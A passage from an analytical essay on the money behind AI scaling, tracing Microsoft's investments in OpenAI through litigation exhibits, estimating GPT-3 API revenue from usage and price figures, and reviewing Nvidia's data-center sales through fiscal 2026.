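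Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Zander thought the publicity would help Azure and such a large order would be useful practice for its supply chain, but he refused to lose a lot of money on it. The public version of the emails omits his cost figures.

OpenAI took the project to Google. VentureBeat's *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI to develop AI technologies* reports that the resulting system trained on 256 graphics cards and 128,000 processor cores. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, cites an estimate that the computing cost millions of dollars. Outsiders thus knew that OpenAI had spent millions on its best-known project, but could not know that it had asked for hundreds of millions.

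The refusal helps explain why the compute record hardly moved after 2017. At least one laboratory wanted to do something much bigger but didn't have the money, and a company that could have funded the project didn't think it was worth it. In 2020, Gwern guessed at much the same division from public evidence alone, but in Google's laboratories rather than at Microsoft.

Microsoft's executives kept discussing OpenAI until January 2018. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, but he thought it was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across many kinds of task. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft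 "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics chips). An executive trying to expand the deal had trouble finding a sponsor for it at Microsoft.

Microsoft executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave, disparage Azure and then share some major innovation with a competitor. Scott would have liked OpenAI's goodwill but wasn't sure it was worth the price.

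### Why Microsoft changed its mind

On June 12, 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, an email that explains much of the reversal. It came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers did not select it. Confino (2024) reported on it that May in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Most of its four pages are still blacked out.

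The readable part of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) discusses the gap between Microsoft and its rivals. Scott admitted he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to produce impressive game-playing programs. He began to take them seriously when they applied the same computing infrastructure to language. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce the larger version of BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even with Google's design to copy. By then, Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Scott found Gmail's suggested text "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

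Nadella forwarded the email that day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. The same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. GeekWire describes their memo in its report on Scott's testimony. Scott argued that building a program without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and talent. Azure also needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build. Google already had one in its own laboratories.

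Gates opposed the deal. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. He objected to depending on OpenAI, and an in-house program would also have needed chips and data centers. His opposition therefore shows only that the money might have gone elsewhere, not that Microsoft came close to staying out of large models.

Nadella also testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. He gave that account years later, after ChatGPT had made the judgment look very good. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it beforehand. In the readable part, he says more about Google's products and Microsoft's infrastructure than about OpenAI's research.

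### OpenAI's public statements about money

OpenAI had spoken publicly about its need for capital. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could take outside investment, with returns to the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. When the Microsoft deal followed in July, OpenAI (2019) again wrote that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and said it would license some of its technology rather than turn to building products. In October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) gave the charity United Way as a comparison, which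 raised $4.6 billion a year.

Private estimates were higher than the public ones and came earlier. OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, according to OpenAI's later account of its dispute with Musk. In a December 2018 email, Musk told Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to matter against Google. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the email, which is an exhibit in the case.

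A company raising money has an obvious reason to describe its needs as enormous, so an outsider could fairly have discounted what OpenAI said about AGI. Its spending plans deserved more credence, because OpenAI would do the spending itself and had secured its first billion dollars four months after asking for billions.

Outsiders also overestimated how much money OpenAI already had. Its founders had announced a commitment of $1 billion in 2015, and Kahn still described this as an endowment in July 2019. But the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors, so Microsoft's $1 billion investment was about seven times everything OpenAI had received in donations. A diligent reader might have suspected this from OpenAI's tax returns, which US nonprofits have to make public. They list revenue of around $13 million for 2016 and $33 million for 2017.

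### How far a billion dollars goes

Microsoft (2019) announced the $1 billion investment on July 22 as part of a multiyear partnership to build a computing platform for OpenAI. The companies published few of the terms. Altman said publicly that the investment was cash. According to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies* (2019), Brockman said that OpenAI could call for the money as needed and expected to spend it in under five years. Azure would be OpenAI's only cloud provider, which reduced the practical difference between cash and cloud credit. A Financial Times report, printed as The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* (2019), said that much of the money would go back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

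Researchers later disputed whether forecasters should have given this investment more weight, but what it could buy is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose that 70 percent went to compute and the rest to salaries and other costs. Suppose also that final training runs took a tenth of the compute budget, which is about their share at OpenAI in 2024 by Denain and Wu's estimate. Then

> $1 billion × 0.7 × 0.1 = $70 million

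That sum would buy about 15 times GPT-3's compute, based on a cost of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and before allowing for cheaper chips. It is more than the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's final run. A laboratory could also spend a larger share of its budget on one model, since $1 billion split evenly over five years is $200 million a year, or 43 times the cost of GPT-3. OpenAI could therefore afford to train a much larger model, even with the investment spread over a long period and money flowing back to Azure.

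Renting also spared OpenAI the biggest expense. Buying hardware like GPT-4's, at an estimated $800 million, would have used up most of the investment, but Microsoft paid for the machines instead. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's total OpenAI-related spending, including infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by that June, compared with $13 billion in investment commitments. Most of the $100 billion probably dates from after ChatGPT, but the investment announced in 2019 also left out the capital Microsoft would have to spend to serve OpenAI.

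Evidence of that capital appeared in May 2020, when Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. The two companies had in fact built their first machine within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. If the chips were Nvidia's V100s, the type that Brown and colleagues named in their paper on GPT-3, each had a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a quarter of that speed, the whole machine delivers

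> 10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

GPT-3's training run of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would then take about 12 days, and a year of continuous work would provide about 30 times as much compute. OpenAI also needed the machine for experiments, and nobody had shown that a single run could use all of it efficiently for a year. Even so, a reader in mid-2020 could see that, without further investment, OpenAI had access to a machine big enough for a run with at least ten times GPT-3's compute.

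Microsoft's $1 billion investment, however, was far too small to keep compute on OpenAI's 2018 trend. Lohn and Musser calculated that a single training run on that trend would have cost more than the whole investment by the middle of 2022. The investment was big enough for a slower trend in which costs doubled every six months from GPT-3's $4.6 million, since a run would then have reached $100 million only in the second half of 2022.

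### From the GPT-3 license to the next ten billion

In September 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive license to GPT-3, and Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The license was narrower than "exclusive" suggests, as Altman explained to Musk in a text message the next month. Microsoft had a copy of the model to use in its own products, but OpenAI could still sell anyone access to it. The license showed that Microsoft saw commercial uses for GPT-3. It was weaker evidence that Microsoft would pay for a successor, because a company can license a finished model without paying for the next one.

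Altman also wrote in the message that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still looked like the best way to get them. By late October he was asking Musk for advice about another investment from Microsoft. In February 2021 he told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted to make them a lot of money as quickly as possible, and in March the companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion.

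Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose their March 2021 deal until January 2023. In the 22 months between, outsiders believed that Microsoft had committed $1 billion, when the true figure was as much as $3 billion. Lyzhov published the note on the plateau in compute one month after the deal closed, and Lohn and Musser published their stall forecast ten months after. None of them could have known about the deal. Of all the private facts, this one would probably have changed a forecast the most. It shows that Microsoft, which had seen OpenAI's work from the inside, was willing to triple its investment after GPT-3.

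Nadella wrote his best-known email from this period a year later, in April 2022. In it he said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report on his testimony. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* explains that IBM built a successful personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small supplier, which became the more powerful company.

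The email could also be a reason to spend less, because someone afraid of depending on a supplier might buy less from it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing away from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door" and wanted to make sure that Microsoft had rights to what OpenAI produced and kept developing its own expertise.

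GeekWire's accounts differ slightly on when the next round began. In one, Microsoft was already preparing in April 2022 to invest another $10 billion, and in the other, negotiations started that summer. Microsoft expected OpenAI to meet a revenue target first. The public learned of the talks in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that they were at an advanced stage. Microsoft completed the investment in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success. The launch may have affected the outcome of the talks, but it cannot have prompted them because they had begun months earlier.

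The exhibits also include a projected return of $92 billion on Microsoft's cumulative $13 billion investment. The figure comes from a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the board in January 2023, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also attributes it to planning documents from early 2023. It therefore cannot have influenced the decisions of 2019 or 2021, although The Next Web describes the whole $13 billion as a bet backed by this projection. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

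Hood's July 2019 comments are the nearest equivalent from the time of the first deal. She observed that the limit on investors' profits was so high that it hardly constrained anyone. She wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure. She gave no estimate in the part that GeekWire describes.

### What a strategic investment reveals

Microsoft invested in OpenAI to improve its own business as well as to gain a share of OpenAI's possible profits. A strategic investor like this may keep investing when the expected profits alone would not justify it.

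Hood's point about Azure can be put as a formula. Let *s* be the share of an investment that the customer spends on the investor's cloud, and *m* the share of the cloud's price that is left after the cost of providing the service. Then

> net cost to the investor = investment × (1 − s × m)

As an illustration, if OpenAI spent 70 percent of its $1 billion on Azure, and Microsoft kept half of that revenue after costs, the investment would cost Microsoft $650 million. The saving depends on spare capacity, because a provider that turns away other customers to serve OpenAI loses what they would have paid. Nadella faced that problem by 2022. In 2019, however, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) reported that Microsoft wanted to attract customers to Azure and show off its cloud for AI. Outsiders could therefore see that the deal would cost Microsoft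 less than its headline price.

A company that fears a rival may base its spending on what the rival does, long before any revenue arrives. Microsoft's records suggest that this fear led to spending only when it was about something specific. In early 2018, its executives feared losing OpenAI to Amazon but still wouldn't fund it. In 2019, they saw Google's search results improve because of a language model that Microsoft had struggled to copy, and they invested $1 billion in OpenAI. If other companies reasoned the same way, each new product built on a large model would push competitors to spend more. But outsiders saw little sign of such a race in 2020, when no rival had yet responded to GPT-3.

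Microsoft's option to invest a second billion dollars shows that it had at least considered investing more, though it could still decline if the early results were poor. An outsider who knew about the option would have treated the first billion as a minimum. Other outsiders had only the announcement's hint that the partnership would run for years and include new supercomputers. Microsoft also had an effective veto over major changes at OpenAI because it had supplied 85 percent of the capital in the for-profit company. That gave it another reason to continue, since few other investors would want to put in large sums without its agreement.

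### What outsiders could infer

By the end of 2020, the public record showed that lack of money would not stop the next big training run. OpenAI had said it intended to spend billions. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it and built it a machine that could handle a model many times the size of GPT-3. A $100 million run would have taken a tenth of that investment. These facts count directly against Pesenti's claim, made five months after Microsoft announced the investment, that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment.

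The record was much less informative about when such a run would happen. By the end of 2021, almost two and a half years after the deal, OpenAI had not announced a model that used more compute than GPT-3. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the money was going into many smaller projects, or that OpenAI had run into technical trouble.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI also gave little reason to expect the later boom in total AI investment. By Jones's figures, Microsoft was spending about $40 billion a year on research and capital projects. The $200 million a year for OpenAI was half of one percent of that. A company might spend that much on a technology it thought had a small chance of becoming important, so the investment was consistent with either mild curiosity or strong belief in the technology.

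In some respects, the emails make large budgets look more likely. They show that OpenAI wanted far more compute in 2017 than its published projects suggested, that top Microsoft executives feared Google, and that by March 2021 Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. An outsider who had read them would have had good reason to expect training runs costing $100 million or more within a few years.

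In other respects they make the outcome look fragile. Microsoft refused OpenAI's biggest request, its technical leaders saw no breakthrough coming, and its co-founder opposed the deal it eventually made. Other investors were also less eager than OpenAI's publicity implied. Scott testified that Altman was raising $500 million in 2018, but if Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital, everyone else had put in only about $176 million. Nadella told the court that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI. As a defendant, he had an interest in stressing the risk Microsoft had taken, but the figures are roughly consistent with his claim.

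It is also unclear how typical Microsoft was. These documents are public because the investment succeeded and the people involved fell out over it. Companies that considered a similar investment and declined have mostly had no reason to publish their emails, and a lawsuit is unlikely to force them to.

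## Paying demand for GPT-3 before ChatGPT

Microsoft agreed to pay for larger models before many customers were buying the existing ones. OpenAI had no settled plan for finding those customers, and AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) describes it as having lacked "a premeditated business model". OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The scaling papers had not addressed whether useful abilities would produce revenue. Sales figures would have been direct evidence on that question, but OpenAI published only usage figures.

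### How OpenAI sold access

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines and sold access through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. A customer's software sent text over the internet, and OpenAI returned the model's continuation and charged by the amount of text. OpenAI (2020) called this a "text in, text out" interface and invited customers to try it on almost any task in English. Customers could use the few-shot method or fine-tune the model on their own data.

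OpenAI publicly gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 while keeping the model on its own machines. Sales would help pay for research, most companies could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

Developers first had to apply for access to a private test, which VentureBeat reported would be free for two months. OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications by late September. Developers who got in also needed OpenAI's approval before releasing a product to the public. OpenAI was especially wary of open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, a description that ChatGPT later fitted closely. The usage figures cover only the uses that OpenAI was willing to approve, so an outsider could not tell from them how many people wanted a general chatbot.

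OpenAI introduced paid plans for GPT-3 in September 2020. *The GPT-3 Family*, an archived reference page, lists one plan at $50 per million tokens for the first 2 million and $80 after that. A larger plan cost $40 per million for the first 10 million and $60 after that. OpenAI later charged by the thousand tokens for four models of different sizes. The largest, Davinci, was the full GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. LLM Reference's *GPT-3 Models by OpenAI* lists the next largest, Curie, at 6.7 billion. Davinci was about 26 times the size of Curie and cost ten times as much to use.

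### From words to dollars

On March 25, 2021, nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gave three figures. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022), 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, so 4.5 billion words are about 6 billion tokens. If customers paid the list price for all of them,

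> yearly revenue = (6 billion ÷ 1,000) × price per 1,000 tokens × 365

At Davinci's price of $0.06, this comes to $360,000 a day, or about $131 million a year. At the $0.0008 price of Ada, the cheapest model, it comes to $4,800 a day, or less than $2 million a year. The technology news site The Decoder recorded the prices of all four models before and after OpenAI cut them in September 2022.

| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens before the cut | Yearly revenue at 6 billion tokens a day | Price after the cut | Yearly revenue at the new price |
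|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | $0.06 | $131 million | $0.02 | $44 million |
| Curie | $0.006 | $13 million | $0.002 | $4.4 million |
| Babbage | $0.0012 | $2.6 million | $0.0005 | $1.1 million |
| Ada | $0.0008 | $1.8 million | $0.0004 | $0.9 million |

At the old prices, the top of the range is 75 times the bottom, and OpenAI did not disclose how the traffic was divided among the models. The true figure could be even higher than the top of the range because customers also paid for the text they sent in, and a request full of examples can be much longer than the reply. Free trial credit for new customers and API use by OpenAI's own researchers would lower the figure.

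GPT-3's price varied by model, so quoting the price of the wrong one can mislead. Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022), in *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI charged developers about a penny for 20,000 words. That was Ada's price after the price cut. Davinci cost about 53 cents for the same number of words.

This rough calculation helps answer a question from a reader of Lyzhov's note, who had asked who had earned back GPT-3's cost of $5 million to $12 million. If customers had used only Curie, a year of sales would have brought in about $13 million, before the expense of running the model. An outsider could reasonably have guessed that GPT-3 would repay its training run in a year or two. At that volume, however, API sales could quickly repay a run costing $100 million or more only if nearly all the traffic went to the most expensive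 model.

### What OpenAI earned

*ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was $28 million. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents that projected just under $30 million. Both figures are less than a quarter of the revenue that March 2021 traffic would imply at the Davinci price.

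If traffic in 2022 had stayed at 6 billion tokens a day, $28 million in revenue would mean an average price of about $0.013 per thousand tokens. Customers would have paid that average at the prices before the cut if a fifth of the tokens had come from Davinci and the rest from Ada. Traffic had probably grown by 2022, which would make the true average lower. Some of the revenue came from other products, such as the image generator DALL-E 2.

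The evidence for 2021 is much thinner. *OpenAI is reportedly worth $29 billion* (The Decoder, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's revenue to date in the tens of millions of dollars. If that covers all of OpenAI's sales since its founding, the total was below $100 million, and subtracting 2022 revenue leaves at most about $70 million for 2020 and 2021 together. The research firm Sacra gives annualized revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $36 million for 2021. But Sacra also gives $200 million for 2022, seven times the figure in the other reports. The $200 million is close to the annual pace of $210 million that Epoch AI lists for the start of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. Sacra may therefore have assigned it to the wrong year, so its 2021 figure deserves little weight.

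OpenAI's costs were far higher than its sales. The documents Kahn saw projected spending of $416 million on computing and data in 2022, $89 million on staff and $39 million on everything else. The total, $544.5 million, is also Kahn's figure for the net loss, so the "loss" seems to leave out revenue. Sales covered about 7 percent of the spending on computing and data, so investors were paying for most of OpenAI's growth in compute. Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* that losses had roughly doubled in 2022, which implies a loss of about $270 million in 2021.

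Microsoft wanted that to change. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. GeekWire found this in the transcript of her deposition. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI hired more salespeople and built up its business with large companies.

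The $100 million target was ambitious. At Davinci's old price, reaching it required about three-quarters of the March 2021 traffic, all of it on Davinci. After the September price cut, it required more than twice the March 2021 traffic. OpenAI ended the year with less than a third of the target, and Microsoft invested anyway. ChatGPT was out by then, so it is impossible to know whether Microsoft would otherwise have enforced the condition. Meeting the target would have covered less than a quarter of the year's computing and data costs, so Microsoft can't have intended it to make OpenAI self-supporting within the year. Microsoft more likely wanted proof that somebody would buy.

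None of this was public before 2022. If outsiders had known the true sales figures in 2021, they would probably have seen a stronger case for a stall, because a company with revenue in the tens of millions and losses several times larger doesn't look like it is about to train models costing hundreds of millions.

### Copilot, Azure and the writing tools

OpenAI's revenue understates what people paid for products that used its models, because other companies sold most of those products. The best known was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot ran on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code. A preview can show that programmers want a tool, but not what they will pay for it. According to SuperSummary's summary of Karen Hao's *Empire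 of AI*, a book about OpenAI, Codex became a source of revenue for Microsoft, but the summary gives no amount.

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing*, an undated list, shows the larger code model at $0.10 per thousand tokens and Davinci at $0.02, which hints that code was worth more than ordinary text. Programmers are expensive and can quickly see whether a suggestion works, so a company can justify paying for a tool that saves them a little time.

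In November 2021 Microsoft announced the Azure OpenAI Service to sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. One of them, the used-car dealer CarMax, used the models to generate thousands of summaries of customer reviews. For a forecaster, Microsoft's decision to have its own sales force sell the models was probably a better commercial signal than another count of developers, because Microsoft had seen how the product sold and risked losing large corporate customers if it disappointed them. Still, a cloud company offers hundreds of services and doesn't expect each of them to become a big business.

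The clearest sign of paying demand came from start-ups selling writing tools. Jasper used OpenAI's models to draft advertisements, emails and blog posts. Dastin and colleagues cite a source who expected Jasper's revenue to double in 2022 to about $80 million, which implies about $40 million in 2021. Jasper had attracted 80,000 marketers, so the average customer paid around $1,000 a year.

Jasper was therefore on course to take in nearly three times as much in 2022 as OpenAI did. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue had come from Jasper, Jasper would have kept about 65 cents of each dollar its customers paid, before its other costs. Anyone who judged demand by OpenAI's sales alone would have missed most of what customers were spending. But Jasper was a private company, and Reuters published the figures in December 2022. In 2021, an outsider could see that such tools existed and had customers without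 knowing that one of them was earning tens of millions of dollars.

The money also came from narrow uses, such as marketing copy, training videos and review summaries. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the video start-up Synthesia, told Reuters that the money was in "a lot of the more boring use cases". Such uses can support good businesses, but they gave little reason to expect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

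### A developer tool or a mass market

Usage is a weak signal of revenue because a word has no fixed value. A game may generate thousands of words for a player who pays nothing, while a company may pay well for a one-paragraph summary of ten thousand complaints. GPT-3's 4.5 billion words a day averaged 15 million for each of the 300 applications, but a few popular ones could have accounted for most of the total. OpenAI did not disclose how many people used the applications, and the same daily output could have given 4.5 million people 1,000 words each or 100 million people 45 words each.

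The figures were a better signal of usefulness. Hundreds of developers had built products, in fields from games to customer support, that passed OpenAI's review. The search company Algolia tested GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles and found that, using the model, it could answer complex questions four times as often as with Google's BERT. OpenAI chose this example for an announcement meant to attract customers, so it doesn't show average performance. Still, it was evidence from outside a research laboratory that a lower loss had brought abilities a business could use.

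According to the March 2021 announcement, many of the developers had no background in AI or software engineering, and some had written their first program with OpenAI's interface. If people could use the model by describing what they wanted, its potential market was far larger than the number of programmers, though this did not show that ordinary people had a daily use for it.

OpenAI's published figures were too vague to show how fast demand was growing. The company had tens of thousands of applications for access in September 2020 and tens of thousands of developers in March 2021. When it ended the waiting list that November, OpenAI (2021) again put the number of developers at tens of thousands and gave no new count of words. That range is so wide that the number could have grown severalfold or hardly at all between the last two announcements. Companies usually publish spectacular growth,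 so the vagueness was mild evidence that there had been none.

A mass market can bring in far more revenue than a niche because it has many more customers, while the price per customer may barely change. For illustration, if 50,000 developers each spend $50 a month, yearly revenue is $30 million, about what OpenAI earned in 2022. If 10 million people each pay $20 a month, the price OpenAI set for its first ChatGPT subscription, yearly revenue is $2.4 billion. The second business earns 80 times as much, although each customer pays less than half the price.

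To tell which kind of business OpenAI had, a forecaster would have needed to know how many people used the applications, how often they came back, and how many would use the model directly if OpenAI let them. OpenAI had some idea of the first two, but nobody knew how many people would use the model directly, because the approval rules discouraged the products that would have shown this.

Investors with more information than the public disagreed about OpenAI's prospects. Its valuation reportedly reached $14 billion in 2021, more than 140 times its total sales through the end of 2022 if those were below $100 million. In 2022, however, some large venture capital firms declined to invest because they doubted that OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. Other investors backed its rivals. Cohere, a start-up partly run by former Google employees, raised $125 million in February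 2022, and the AI start-up Adept announced $65 million in funding that April. Investors were evidently betting on what the technology might become, and current sales did not resolve their disagreement.

### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI could see the requests, payments and returning customers, so its expectations help show whether better data would have revealed the mass market. In early 2022 one of its teams began building a chat interface, mainly to improve the models through constant feedback from conversations. Kahn reports that the first outside testers did not like it much, and according to Brockman, they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build specialized chatbots for professionals but lacked the right training data, and eventually decided to release the general one. Brockman admitted that he had not known whether it would work. Altman said in January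 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence of whether it expected ChatGPT to succeed than later claims of surprise, because people may enjoy calling a great success a surprise. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free, and Altman described it as a "research preview" that used existing technology. The company introduced a subscription only two months later. Two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from Twitter, although Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. By mid-January, Altman was telling Nadella that OpenAI had run out of computing capacity.

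Some of this evidence has other explanations. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being very informed, so its ignorance may reflect how Altman ran the company. Microsoft was short of computing capacity in 2022 regardless of what OpenAI expected. The free launch is harder to explain another way, because OpenAI was far behind a revenue target that it believed its next investment depended on. If it had foreseen millions of people willing to pay, it would probably have had a subscription ready. Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who runs the start-up Hume AI, told Reuters two weeks after the launch that he thought OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a demonstration and a free way to collect feedback, not as a business.

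OpenAI's forecasts remained cautious even after ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI had recently told investors to expect $200 million of revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Epoch AI lists revenue of about $1 billion for 2023. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), puts annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024.

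## Nvidia's data-center revenue and what investors expected

In the year to January 2022, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, took in $10.6 billion from data centers, nearly 400 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue of about $28 million. Nvidia is publicly traded, so it has to report its sales every quarter, and bank analysts forecast those sales in advance. Outsiders could therefore see how much was being spent on AI hardware and what well-informed people expected next.

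### What the sales figure contains

Anyone who trains or runs a large model has to pay for chips before the model earns anything, if it ever does, so chip sales show spending earlier than AI companies' revenue does. According to Lohn and Musser, Nvidia had about 80 percent of the data-center market, so its sales cover most of the spending on chips. Its sales figures don't include the TPUs that Google uses in its own data centers, or the cost of buildings and electricity.

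Nvidia's data-center customers also used its chips for much besides training models. On Nvidia's February 2020 call with investors, finance chief Colette Kress reported record sales of both the V100, used mainly for training, and the T4, used mainly for inference, which means running a finished model (transcript in Statementdog, *輝達 (NVDA) 2020 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 2020). Customers also used the T4 for cloud gaming, rendering and virtual desktops. Much of the AI work consisted of recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows each visitor. Scientists bought chips too, and Nvidia (2021) describes researchers simulating a coronavirus, atom by atom, on a government supercomputer with 28,000 of them.

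Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes equipment for linking servers, makes its data-center revenue harder to compare over time. The purchase was completed in April 2020, and SiliconANGLE (2019) put the price at $6.9 billion. Large AI clusters need such equipment, so it belongs in a measure of AI investment. But the purchase also added Mellanox's existing sales to Nvidia's revenue, which raised the reported total without any increase in customer spending.

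Cryptocurrency mining mostly affected Nvidia's business outside data centers. Nvidia sold $550 million of dedicated mining processors in fiscal 2022 and did not count them as data-center revenue.

### Ten years of sales

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, as Our World in Data notes, so fiscal 2022 is almost the same as calendar 2021. The figures up to fiscal 2022 come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results* and its counterparts for fiscal 2019, 2021 and 2022. GovCon Wire gives the total for fiscal 2024, and Nvidia (2026) gives the total for fiscal 2026. The entries for fiscal 2023 and 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in those two reports.

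| Fiscal year | Ended | Data-center revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | January 29, 2017 | $0.83 billion | |
| 2018 | January 28, 2018 | $1.93 billion | +133% |
| 2019 | January 27, 2019 | $2.93 billion | +52% |
| 2020 | January 26, 2020 | $2.98 billion | +2% |
| 2021 | January 31, 2021 | $6.70 billion | +124% |
| 2022 | January 30, 2022 | $10.6 billion | +58% |
| 2023 | January 29, 2023 | about $15.0 billion | +41% |
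| 2024 | January 28, 2024 | $47.5 billion | +217% |
| 2025 | January 26, 2025 | about $115 billion | +143% |
| 2026 | January 25, 2026 | $193.7 billion | +68% |

In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, about ten times the total for all of fiscal 2022.

Nvidia's newest figures are in some doubt because American newspapers reported in November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, was investigating the company's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Estrada (2026) writes in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* that questions about the accounts persist. Only very large errors would change the overall picture of growth, since sales have grown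 more than tenfold since fiscal 2022.

Higher prices account for some of that growth. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65 percent in fiscal 2022 to 75 percent in fiscal 2025. Revenue is still a fair measure of investment because buyers did spend the money, but it would exaggerate growth in the number of chips.

### The flat year before GPT-3

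Data-center sales hardly grew in the year to January 2020. They had reached $792 million in the quarter to October 2018, then fell to $679 million in the next quarter, when Nvidia reported "a broad-based slowdown across our customers". According to DataCentreNews UK, they fell again in the quarter to April 2019, to $634 million, 10 percent less than a year earlier, although sales for inference grew. Nvidia (2019) blamed a "near-term pause in demand from hyperscale customers", meaning the biggest cloud and internet companies. CRN's *Nvidia Q1 2020* explains that these companies had slowed their purchases while they put their existing capacity to use.

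A pause like this can happen even when customers are using more AI every month, because chips last for years. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 chips and wants 50 percent more, so it buys 50. The next year it owns 150 and wants 30 percent more, so it buys 45. Its stock of chips has grown by 30 percent, while Nvidia's sales to it have fallen by 10 percent.

Outsiders could not know whether this explanation was right, because sales would also have fallen if the cloud companies had found AI less useful than they had hoped. The pause coincided with the plateau in the compute record, which made a general loss of interest in AI more plausible.

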